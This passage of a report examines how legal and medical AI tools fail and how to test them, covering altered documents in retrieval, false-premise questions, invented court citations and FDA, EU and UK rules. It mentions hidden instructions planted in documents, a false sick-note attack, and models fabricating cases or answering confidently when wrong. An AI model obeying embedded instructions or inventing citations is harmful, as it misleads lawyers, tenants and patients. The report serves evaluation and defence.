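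Lou and Shin call this far from definitive, and it is weak evidence about tenants. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so chance could explain the changes in ranking. Few people misspell every fourth word, and random typos can also change what a question means. In the example Lou and Shin print, a typo turns "on" into "no" where somebody values a property "on demand of Katrina".

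The experiment also doesn't cover tenants who omit a fact because they don't know it matters, which may be the biggest problem. Lou and Shin cite research on general prompts in which models assumed missing details without saying so 41% of the time. To test this in law, researchers could describe a dispute to volunteers and have them write their own questions, as Bean and colleagues did with medical scenarios.

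Models can also answer badly when the prompt is cleanly worded. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) found that older Llama and Gemini models were vulnerable to changes in letters and words across several languages. But their accuracy on legal reasoning tests such as LEXam was often below 50%, so a developer who fixed only that vulnerability would leave most of the errors in place.

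### Misleading legal documents

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a model along with the user's question. This gives the model up-to-date law, but a faulty document can lead to a wrong answer.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) measured both effects with 1,127 multiple-choice questions on European Union law. Each question concerns two linked documents, such as a regulation and a later one that repealed it. A Gemini model wrote the questions. The tested models answered them with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents the researchers had altered, for example by changing the date a rule took effect. The instructions allowed the models to ignore material that seemed misleading. For comparison, the researchers ran a similar test with medical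 questions from MedQA.

| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, correct documents | EU law, altered documents | Medicine, altered material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 44% | 80% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% | 12% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53% | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 88% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% | 55% |
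| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 19% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered documents led every model except Llama towards wrong answers. Altering only a fifth of the text still cut GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy sharply, to about 36%.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models, especially those built to reason at length, are worse at resisting false authority. They point out that GPT-OSS 120B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, and suggest that reasoning models may generate justifications for whatever text they receive. The medical results don't fit this explanation, because the two GPT-OSS models did much better than all the others on the medical tests.

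The medical and legal halves of the test also differ in how much the models needed the documents. Correct documents raised scores by 21 to 36 percentage points in law but by three or less in medicine, where the models could already answer most questions without them. A wrong document will naturally lower scores more when the model has to rely on it.

Part of the argument about size rests on an index of resistance, which works out as follows:

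resistance = error rate with correct documents ÷ error rate with altered documents

Llama scores 0.47 (32.0 ÷ 68.2) and GPT-OSS 120B scores 0.09 (7.5 ÷ 86.6). But much of Llama's lead comes from getting 32% of the questions wrong when given the correct documents. A model that ignored documents would be useless for legal research and would still get the top score of 1.

The altered documents may also be an unfair test. If an altered regulation gave 2019 as its effective date, a careful lawyer would believe it too, unless she had reason to doubt her copy. A tool that relied on its training over the text of the statute would give outdated answers whenever the law had changed since that training. The better protection is to take statutes from an official source and to label an opponent's brief as argument, so that the tool doesn't treat it as law. The low scores show how much a law firm depends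 on the quality of the documents its tool uses.

### False premises and missing answers

The falsehood can also come from the user. AdversaRiskQA has 200 questions on health, 100 on finance and 100 on law. Each starts with "As we know" and a false statement, then asks a question. Another model judges whether a reader of the answer would realise that the statement was false. People who checked a sample of these judgements agreed with 90% to 95% of them.

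Some models returned nothing, repeated the prompt or produced stray formatting, so Szelestey and colleagues scored the models twice. They first counted every invalid answer as wrong, then removed every question that any model had answered invalidly. The percentages they report imply that 60 of the 100 law questions remained. The table combines their basic and advanced law questions.

| Model | All 100 law questions | Remaining 60 |
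|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 71% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 68% |

Qwen3-Next-80B ranks first or third, depending on how blank answers are scored. Neither scoring method suits every buyer. Counting a blank answer as wrong exaggerates the danger, because a blank leaves the user without help but doesn't confirm her mistake. Removing the unanswered questions hides the fact that many of those in law concerned police powers, arrest and detention, where somebody without a lawyer may need help urgently. A buyer would learn more from separate figures for corrected premises, uncorrected premises and missing answers.

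Some failing responses also contain a correct answer. One prompt contains the claim that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason, followed by a question about who authorises a search warrant. Five of the six models failed on it. A model that replied "a judge" would have answered the question correctly but still failed for leaving the first claim uncorrected. A lawyer might not mind that omission, but a member of the public could go on believing the false claim. The prompt also doesn't specify a country.

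### Invented citations in court

The best-documented failure outside these tests is the invented citation. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

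The most famous failure occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find support for their argument. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned these, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, also written by ChatGPT. In June 2023, the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion.

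A person without a lawyer can lose more. Charlotin's database includes a case from the same month in Maine, *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, in which a self-represented litigant cited two invented cases. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay legal fees and costs.

False citations have also appeared in filings by large firms and in corrected briefs. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* reports that an urgent brief filed by Sullivan & Cromwell in April 2026 contained more than 40 false citations, including misquotations, which the opposing lawyers spotted. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a brief with fake cases and then a corrected version with more of them.

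Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order from a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. The judge called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 an appeals court vacated the injunction he later granted and reassigned the case to another judge. In Oklahoma, a state judge admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

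### Why the count gives no failure rate

The 2,334 cases are a count of detected failures, and nobody knows how many legal filings involve AI. The cases would be about 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, or about 0.02% of ten million. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

The count also misses errors that nobody noticed. Opposing lawyers are well placed to find an invented case, but they don't always look. Currier (2026) reproduces an *ABA Journal* report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to point out fake citations in the other side's filings. Trackers use different rules for which cases to count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

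The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. His explanation has some support from outside law, where an analysis that is not yet peer reviewed found that newer models almost never invented academic sources (reported in UA.News, *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*).

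The recent figures are probably incomplete, though. Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI, noted that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October. The total rose by 150 in about six weeks, but Charlotin had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter by then. At least 33 of the additions must therefore belong to earlier quarters, and more may follow. A fall in invented cases also wouldn't show that subtler errors, which courts are less likely to notice, had become rarer.

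### Tools built for legal research

Specialised legal research tools that retrieve real cases can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, in which leading tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. At those rates, a lawyer who asked ten independent questions would have an 84% to 98% chance of getting at least one faulty answer. Vendors may have improved their products since then, so the study is now more useful as a model for a buyer's own test than as a guide to any current product.

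Vendors' claims about hallucinations deserve some caution. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin compared past and present marketing and found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

Court records can't show whether specialised tools are safer than general chatbots. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots, but that could just mean that more people use chatbots. Social Science Space reports that most records of these incidents don't name the model. The tools named in the others include the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two best-known legal research services.

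### Hostile prompts or unchecked answers

The fifth premise is that a model's test errors correspond to the harm it does in use. In the court cases described above, nobody seems to have been trying to make the model fail. The lawyers in *Mata* made an ordinary research request, and the harm came from filing the answer without looking up the cases it cited. Court records seldom include the prompts, so some of the other 2,334 cases may have involved more unusual requests, but a model can invent cases in reply to a sensible question.

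The four tests with numerical results in this section would not have exposed the problem, because a tool could score 100% on all of them and still invent a case whenever a lawyer asked for supporting authority. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models to choose a winner. Lou and Shin used multiple-choice questions, as did Molfetta and colleagues. The main score in AdversaRiskQA depends only on whether the model corrects a false premise.

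A much simpler test would have worked. The tester asks for authorities on questions from a firm's everyday work, with no tricks, and checks every citation. LawDistrict, a seller of legal forms, analyzed 3,609 recorded errors, and its results, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, show that some of these checks are harder than others.

| Error | Share of recorded errors | How to find it |
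|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Look up the citation |
| The case exists but doesn't say what the filing claims | 26% | Read the opinion |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Search the opinion for the words |

Software can do the first and third checks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for comparing AI's work with court records, built by the Free Law Project, a US non-profit. The second check needs somebody who can read a judgment. Because this check takes the most effort, courts and opponents probably miss more errors of that kind, and the true share of such errors may be well above 26%.

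If a firm tested 100 questions drawn at random from its own work and found no faulty citations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on the share of answers with a faulty citation. The firm would still need adversarial tests for work where an opponent supplies a document. Charlotin's database tracks invented material. It would probably never include a brief whose hidden instructions made a tool leave out an important case, so the absence of such cases isn't evidence that they are rare.

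### The lawyer and the tenant

The same wrong answer from the legal research tool can do very different harm to its two users. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 answers cite an invented case and another 20 misdescribe a real one. A tenant who checks nothing relies on all 50 wrong answers. A lawyer who confirms only that each case exists still relies on the 20 misdescriptions. If she also reads the opinions and notices three-quarters of the misdescriptions, she relies on five.

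An update that halved the number of invented cases would cut the tenant's total to 35 but would not help either lawyer, just as fixing obvious errors did little for the hospital's patients. A company that sells to both lawyers and tenants therefore needs separate evidence for each group.

These figures assume that lawyers check, as their professional duties require, but the filings described above show that some don't. A firm could plant errors to measure how often its lawyers catch them, as the hospital could with its clinicians.

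People without lawyers account for most of the recorded cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher quoted in Willison (2025), found that they were the majority in the US entries in Charlotin's database, and LawDistrict puts their share at 60%. This doesn't show that they make more mistakes per filing than lawyers. Lou and Shin cite estimates that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer, compared with 27% of federal civil cases. Nobody can compare their error rate with that of lawyers without knowing how many of them use AI.

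The worst outcome for a tenant may also never appear in court records. If the tool wrongly tells her that she has no defence against eviction, she may move out without filing anything, and no judge or opposing lawyer will see the answer.

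## What regulators, courts and professional bodies require

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a score that a language model must reach on an adversarial test before a hospital or law firm can use it. Medical regulators can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, but only if it counts as a medical device. In law, most rules apply to the lawyer, litigant or judge who uses a tool, and nobody has to approve the tool itself.

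### When software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, US law has excluded decision support software that meets all four of the conditions explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor;
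2. work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines;
3. make recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement;
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Small differences in function can determine whether FDA regulates software. FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from details such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

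The hospital assistant may or may not count as a device. It writes for a clinician, which helps with the third condition, but a draft that only tells the patient to take her tablets doesn't let the clinician review the basis for that advice. FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing how they validated the software, showing the relevant facts about the patient, and flagging missing or corrupted data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the advice. If the hospital let the assistant advise patients directly, it would meet the definition of a device.

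The exemption depends on whether a clinician can check the recommendations, without requiring evidence that clinicians catch the errors. FDA discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. But FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale, so the maker could sell an exempt assistant without running an adversarial test or measuring how many bad drafts clinicians notice.

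### How general health chatbots can fall outside the rules

Whether software is a medical device depends on its maker's intended use, which regulators judge from labels, instructions and advertising. A company that offers a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions can argue that it has no medical purpose, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The same model would come under FDA oversight if the company advertised it for diagnosing patients.

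Under EU and UK law, whether software is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it.

Products that promote general wellness can also avoid FDA review in the United States. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that analyses users' data and gives personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA.

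The FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a patient-facing chatbot any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Such a disclaimer may change the product's stated purpose without changing its advice. The man who ate sodium bromide was using a general chatbot, and no device review would have covered his question.

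### What FDA asks for when software is a device

FDA's fullest advice on evidence for most AI devices that need its review is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It was still a draft in July 2026, and FDA has put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance. The draft recommends assessing robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in input data "as appropriate", depending on the risk. Such changes would seem to include typos and missing records.

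FDA's draft guidance covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. It lists "model evasion", in which attackers craft inputs to deceive a model, and asks for tests that include feeding the software malformed data and trying to break into the system. Testers could include jailbreaks and hidden instructions, but the draft doesn't specify either. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a paper mainly about attackers who corrupt training data, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues conclude that regulators rarely mandate adversarial robustness testing.

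The draft asks for much more about ordinary performance:

- Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.
- If clinicians supply the reference answers, the developer should report how many took part, their qualifications and how much they disagreed.
- The developer should set the criteria for success in advance, justify them clinically, and justify the sample size.
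- For some devices, the developer should test the clinician and the software together.

A developer who did all this would have evidence for much of the first, second, third and fifth premises of the argument for deployment. The FDA sets no general pass mark, so the developer proposes a limit and FDA reviewers decide whether that limit is good enough.

A model can also change after FDA has reviewed it. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a developer can describe planned changes, and the tests each must pass, in its original submission. If FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. A fixed test set is well suited to comparing the versions before and after a change. The plan is less help if another company supplies the assistant's underlying model and updates it without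 warning.

### FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no requirements. It outlines a "competency assessment", loosely based on how physicians train and qualify, that would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation that the device works as intended (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists possible forms of confirmation, such as running the device on past patient records, or during real care without letting its output affect anyone. Either would give a hospital much better evidence of how the device handles messages from the hospital's own patients than a list of jailbreaks would.

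FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The statistical case for this is that the hospital assistant would take under four months to draft the roughly 300,000 replies needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. But someone has to check those replies, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. If clinicians audited a random 1% of a year's million drafts and found none dangerous, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000, or up to 300 dangerous drafts a year.

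RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice. FDA has given "Breakthrough" status to at least two generative systems that draft chest X-ray reports. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this status is meant to speed up development and review, and doesn't mean that FDA has cleared or approved a device. A hospital shouldn't count Breakthrough status as evidence of safety.

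### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose recommendations a clinician can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that examines the manufacturer's evidence. The hospital assistant could need outside assessment in the EU but not in the United States. The Regulation requires software to perform reliably for its intended use, but doesn't mention adversarial prompts.

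Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Providers choose these metrics and thresholds themselves but must define them before testing.

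Under the EU AI Act, an AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. The Act also classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A legal research tool may therefore be high-risk when a court uses it but not when a law firm does. Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt.

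These duties don't apply yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including courts and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The testing is meant to reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms on a very large scale, so the results may reveal little about advice on medication or evictions. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but this threshold measures computing effort, not safety.

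In Great Britain, older device rules let manufacturers certify some low-risk software themselves, while higher-risk products need outside assessment. The NHS in England has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their software. Both call for a record of hazards and a safety case, but neither sets a maximum failure rate or prescribes an adversarial test.

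### What lawyers and judges must do

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, interprets the professional rules on which most US states base their own. A lawyer must understand the abilities and limits of the AI tools she uses, and how thoroughly she must check their output depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many contracts may not have to check every summary if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

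The opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. Suppose she checks 50 summaries and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be about 6%, so among another 950 contracts there might be 57 faulty summaries. That could be acceptable for sorting documents, but not for finding the one clause a case depends on. Still, her test uses the firm's own contracts, which makes it more relevant to her work than most published benchmarks.

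Later guidance puts more responsibility on managers. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers do so.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covered invented citations in US federal courts. When lawyers or people representing themselves sign a filing, they certify that they have made reasonable inquiries and that the law supports their arguments. Some judges have added requirements for AI. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against traditional legal sources. A federal appeals court proposed a similar certificate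 but dropped the idea in 2024. A lawyer's obligations can therefore depend on the court and the judge.

Any California state court that allows generative AI must adopt a policy on its use, and the policy must require judges and staff to take reasonable steps to verify the output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against using AI for legal research.

None of these rules requires a vendor to show how often its tool fails. They give the tenant little protection because she has no professional duty to check citations before relying on an answer, and no lawyer to check them for her. Consumer law may help after the event. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", partly because the company hadn't tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

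Regulators sometimes examine the service itself. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm in England that uses AI to help clients recover small debts. The system can't propose case law, which removes the most obvious way it could produce fabricated cases. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work.

### Should regulators set a number?

The table compares the main rules. "Before use" means before a hospital, firm or court relies on the product.

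| Rule | Who or what it covers | Robustness or adversarial testing named? | Maximum failure rate? | Who checks the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US decision support exemption | Software advising clinicians that meets four conditions | No | No | No regulator before use |
| FDA device review | Software that counts as a device | Both, in draft guidance | No general limit | FDA, for devices that need its review |
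| EU device law | Software with a medical purpose | Reliability only | No | Usually a notified body |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI | Robustness and measures against attacks | Provider sets its own | Notified body for devices; provider itself for court tools |
| British device rules | Software with a medical purpose | No specific adversarial test | No | Manufacturer or outside body, depending on risk |
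| ABA Opinion 512 | US lawyers | No | No | The lawyer |
| Rule 11 | Anyone signing a US federal civil filing | No | No | Judge and opponent, after filing |

Regulators have good reasons not to set a single limit on failure rates. The tolerable rate depends on how much harm a failure does, test methods change faster than legislation, and developers would soon train their models to pass any fixed test set that the law prescribed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

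A limit would also mean little unless the law specified how to measure the rate. Suppose a law capped the attack success rate at 5%, and each attempt to get a false sick note from the hospital assistant had a 1% chance of working. The assistant would pass if testers made one attempt per request, but fail if they made ten independent attempts and counted any success, because the rate would then be 9.6%.

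A developer who can choose the prompts, the number of attempts, the definition of failure and the limit for passing can usually find a test that its product will pass. Setting the limit in advance prevents the developer from moving it after seeing the results, but not from choosing an easy test. This matters most when the developer does its own assessment, as with court tools under the AI Act, or when no regulator sees the evidence, as with exempt medical software in the United States and most legal research tools. It matters less when the FDA or a notified body can reject the test plan.

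Regulators could standardise the method and let the limit vary with the use. For each serious type of failure, a developer would have to state the highest rate it considers tolerable, report how many attempts each prompt received, and show that the upper bound on the measured rate is below that limit. A developer that ran only 100 tests and found no failures could claim only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and an outside reviewer could then decide whether that was good enough for patients.

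## Deciding whether to deploy: the evidence needed and how to weigh it

The sixth premise is that the remaining risk is acceptable. No test can establish this by itself, because people have to judge how much harm they will accept in return for the tool's benefits.

Dong and colleagues describe several principles that regulators use to decide whether a system is safe enough. A British principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort of reducing it further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. A system can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the hospital assistant leads to half as many dangerous mistakes as the present service. It meets the French standard, but it fails the British one if the hospital hasn't installed a cheap automatic dose check that would halve the mistakes again.

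A hospital or law firm can reach a decision in eight steps:

1. Define the use and the failures that matter.
2. Set a tolerable rate for each severity of failure.
3. Write a robustness specification for the task.
4. Run fault-finding tests and repair what they reveal.
5. Run acceptance tests on representative inputs.
6. Test the whole system with the people who will use it.
7. Release in stages, with monitoring and rules for stopping.
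8. Retest after every change of model, prompt or data source.

A hospital that chooses its tolerable rate after seeing the acceptance test results will be tempted to choose one the assistant has already met.

### Defining the use and the tolerable failures

Zhao gives an example of a claim precise enough to test: a company will accept a given version of a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The 2.5% is invented, but the claim specifies the users, version, unit to count, severity and confidence level. Zhao also wants assessors to decide beforehand how to count conversations that the customer abandons or the model passes to a person.

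For the hospital assistant, the claim might cover draft replies to adults who ask about scans and regular medicines, and exclude emergencies. The hospital can list the ways this could go wrong using a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. A group of specialists applies guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to each thing the system is meant to do. For advice on tablets, they might use "no" to identify a draft with no warning about a dangerous combination, and "too much" to identify a doubled dose.

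The hospital then needs to convert a limit on harm to patients into a limit on the model's errors. Engineers do this with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce an accident. A severe error reaches a patient if the draft contains one and the clinician misses it, so the hospital multiplies the two probabilities.

Suppose the hospital will tolerate ten severe errors in a million replies. If clinicians catch 90% of severe errors, the drafts can contain up to 100 per million, and about 30,000 tests without a severe error would support the claim that they stay within that limit. If clinicians catch only half, the limit falls to 20 per million and the hospital needs about 150,000 such tests. The hospital should therefore measure its clinicians' catch rate before planning the acceptance test.

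Multiplying assumes that whatever caused the model's error does not also make the clinician more likely to miss it. If the records system opens the wrong patient's page for both the model and the clinician, both will probably be wrong, and multiplying will understate the risk.

### Writing a robustness specification

A robustness specification lists the conditions under which a model must still do its task well. The pharmacy chatbot specification by Xian and colleagues has nine entries, including typos, missing information, conversations of up to 12 turns, drug interactions, dosage limits and drugs that don't exist. Xian and colleagues choose entries by their importance to the task and want to be able to turn each one into a few measurable tests.

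A specification for the two example products might begin like this:

| Condition | Hospital assistant | Legal research tool |
|---|---|---|
| Typos or a paraphrase | Same advice | Same law |
| Missing information | Ask which drug the patient takes | Ask which country or state the dispute is in |
| A new fact that matters | Change the advice | Change the answer and the authorities |
| A mistaken belief | Check it against the record | Correct it before answering |
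| A test or case that doesn't exist | Report that it can't be found | Report that it can't be found |
| Instructions inside a document | Ignore them and finish the draft | Ignore them and finish the summary |
| A request outside the agreed use | Pass the message to staff | Decline and name another source of help |

When a red team finds a failure that fits none of the entries in the specification, the hospital has to decide whether it forgot an entry or the failure is irrelevant to how it will use the model. Xian and colleagues suggest also using the specification as a template for failure reports after release. The hospital could then compare the conditions that cause failures in use with those that caused failures in testing.

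### Why a repaired failure needs new test items

Suppose testers write 30 messages in which a patient claims that her doctor approved a higher dose, and the assistant accepts the claim in 12 of them. The developer changes the assistant's instructions and reruns those 12 messages, and the assistant passes all of them.

The assistant may have learned only to distrust this wording, as in the sick note example. Some of the improvement may also be luck. The testers picked these 12 messages because the assistant had failed on them, so the results could only stay the same or improve. If the assistant accepted any such claim 40% of the time at random, about seven of the 12 would pass on a second run with no repair.

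Somebody who hasn't seen the repair should therefore write new messages by the same method. If none of 60 new messages fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for such messages is about 5%. The new set should also include messages from patients whose doctors did approve a higher dose, because the assistant may now reject every claim of a doctor's approval.

Repeating an acceptance test causes a similar problem, even with new messages each time. Suppose an unsafe assistant has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the developer makes an ineffective change after each failure and retests, the assistant has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵). Kaur recommends registering the failure categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision rule before deciding on deployment. The hospital should also ask how many times the developer ran the test.

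### Acting on an adversarial failure

An adversarial failure can justify blocking the release, narrowing the use, adding a safeguard, or only recording it. The choice depends on how severe the failure would be, whether anyone is likely to send such a prompt, how often the failure recurs, and whether a reviewer would catch it. The examples below are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Plausible in use? | Recurs | Would review catch it? | Response |
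|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant confirms a dose that no doctor approved | High | Yes, as a mistake or a lie | 40% of tries | Often not | Block release until repaired |
| Assistant gives unsafe advice about scans in pregnancy | High | Yes | 10% of tries | Sometimes | Narrow the use and send these messages to staff |
| Legal tool cites a case that doesn't exist | High for a tenant | Yes | 3% of tries | A lawyer might, a tenant wouldn't | Add software that looks up every citation |
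| Assistant returns a poem when a message is in computer code | Low | Hardly | Every time | Yes | Record it |

The hospital shouldn't dismiss a failure just because it rarely recurs. If a message produces a dangerous draft once in 500 tries and patients send 5,000 messages like it a year, the hospital can expect ten dangerous drafts a year. For deliberate attacks, testers should judge how plausible an attack is by what the attacker could gain and how many attempts the system allows, since past frequency is a poor guide.

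A single bad result still needs checking before anyone acts on it. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, by Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, reports how 11 models, all now fairly old, handled 690 medical scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero at least once. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.887 and never scored below 0.53. The researchers, who work for the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, conclude that worst cases and variation indicate clinical reliability better than averages do. But the lowest of 690 scores can come from a single answer, so a hospital should rerun that scenario several times before rejecting the model with the higher average.

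Human reviewers in the same study found that the automated scorer overrated sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step, in cases such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts. A hurried clinician could make the same mistake, so the hospital shouldn't assume that clinicians' review will catch these omissions.

Users without expertise may be unable to tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small Apple model that developers can build into apps. The model confidently answered 69% of 110 questions that contained a false premise. The researchers then tried to separate its confident right answers from its confident wrong ones using 15 visible features, including length, hedging and stated confidence. Their software scored 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

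They also tested a safeguard that runs the same question through the model several times and withholds the answer if the replies conflict. It cut confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions still answered rose from 43% to 83%. The safeguard takes extra computing, leaves more questions unanswered, and can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Utah has had to make such a decision about an AI system that the health technology company Doctronic runs there to renew existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside red team found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office let the pilot continue because it judged that the safeguards greatly limited the likelihood of harm to typical users and that "hard stops" prevented unauthorised dispensing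 of controlled drugs. A licensed clinician also had to authorise every renewal.

That decision is defensible while clinicians approve each renewal in advance. But the pilot's later phases remove that approval, and harm to typical users isn't the main concern when somebody sets out to obtain a drug. The office should therefore reconsider the red team's findings before the next phase.

### Testing the whole system

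A maker's test results may not apply to the system the hospital installs. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, including no supporting documents, evidence chosen by clinicians, and documents found by automatic search. These conditions accounted for more of the variation in every safety measure than model family did. The hospital should therefore test the assistant with its own records system, instructions and filters.

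The tested product can also differ from the delivered one when published benchmarks include specialised versions of a model that outside developers can't use, as Apple's do. Pandey and colleagues audited Apple's general model because it is the one available to those developers.

Once the hospital has the real configuration, it can measure how people use it by planting errors for clinicians to catch and giving volunteer patients invented cases, as described earlier.

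### Releasing in stages

Utah's pilots show how a staged release can work. Healthesystems reports that physicians review Doctronic's renewals for the first 250 patients before pharmacies receive them, and review those for the next 1,000 afterwards. (According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.)

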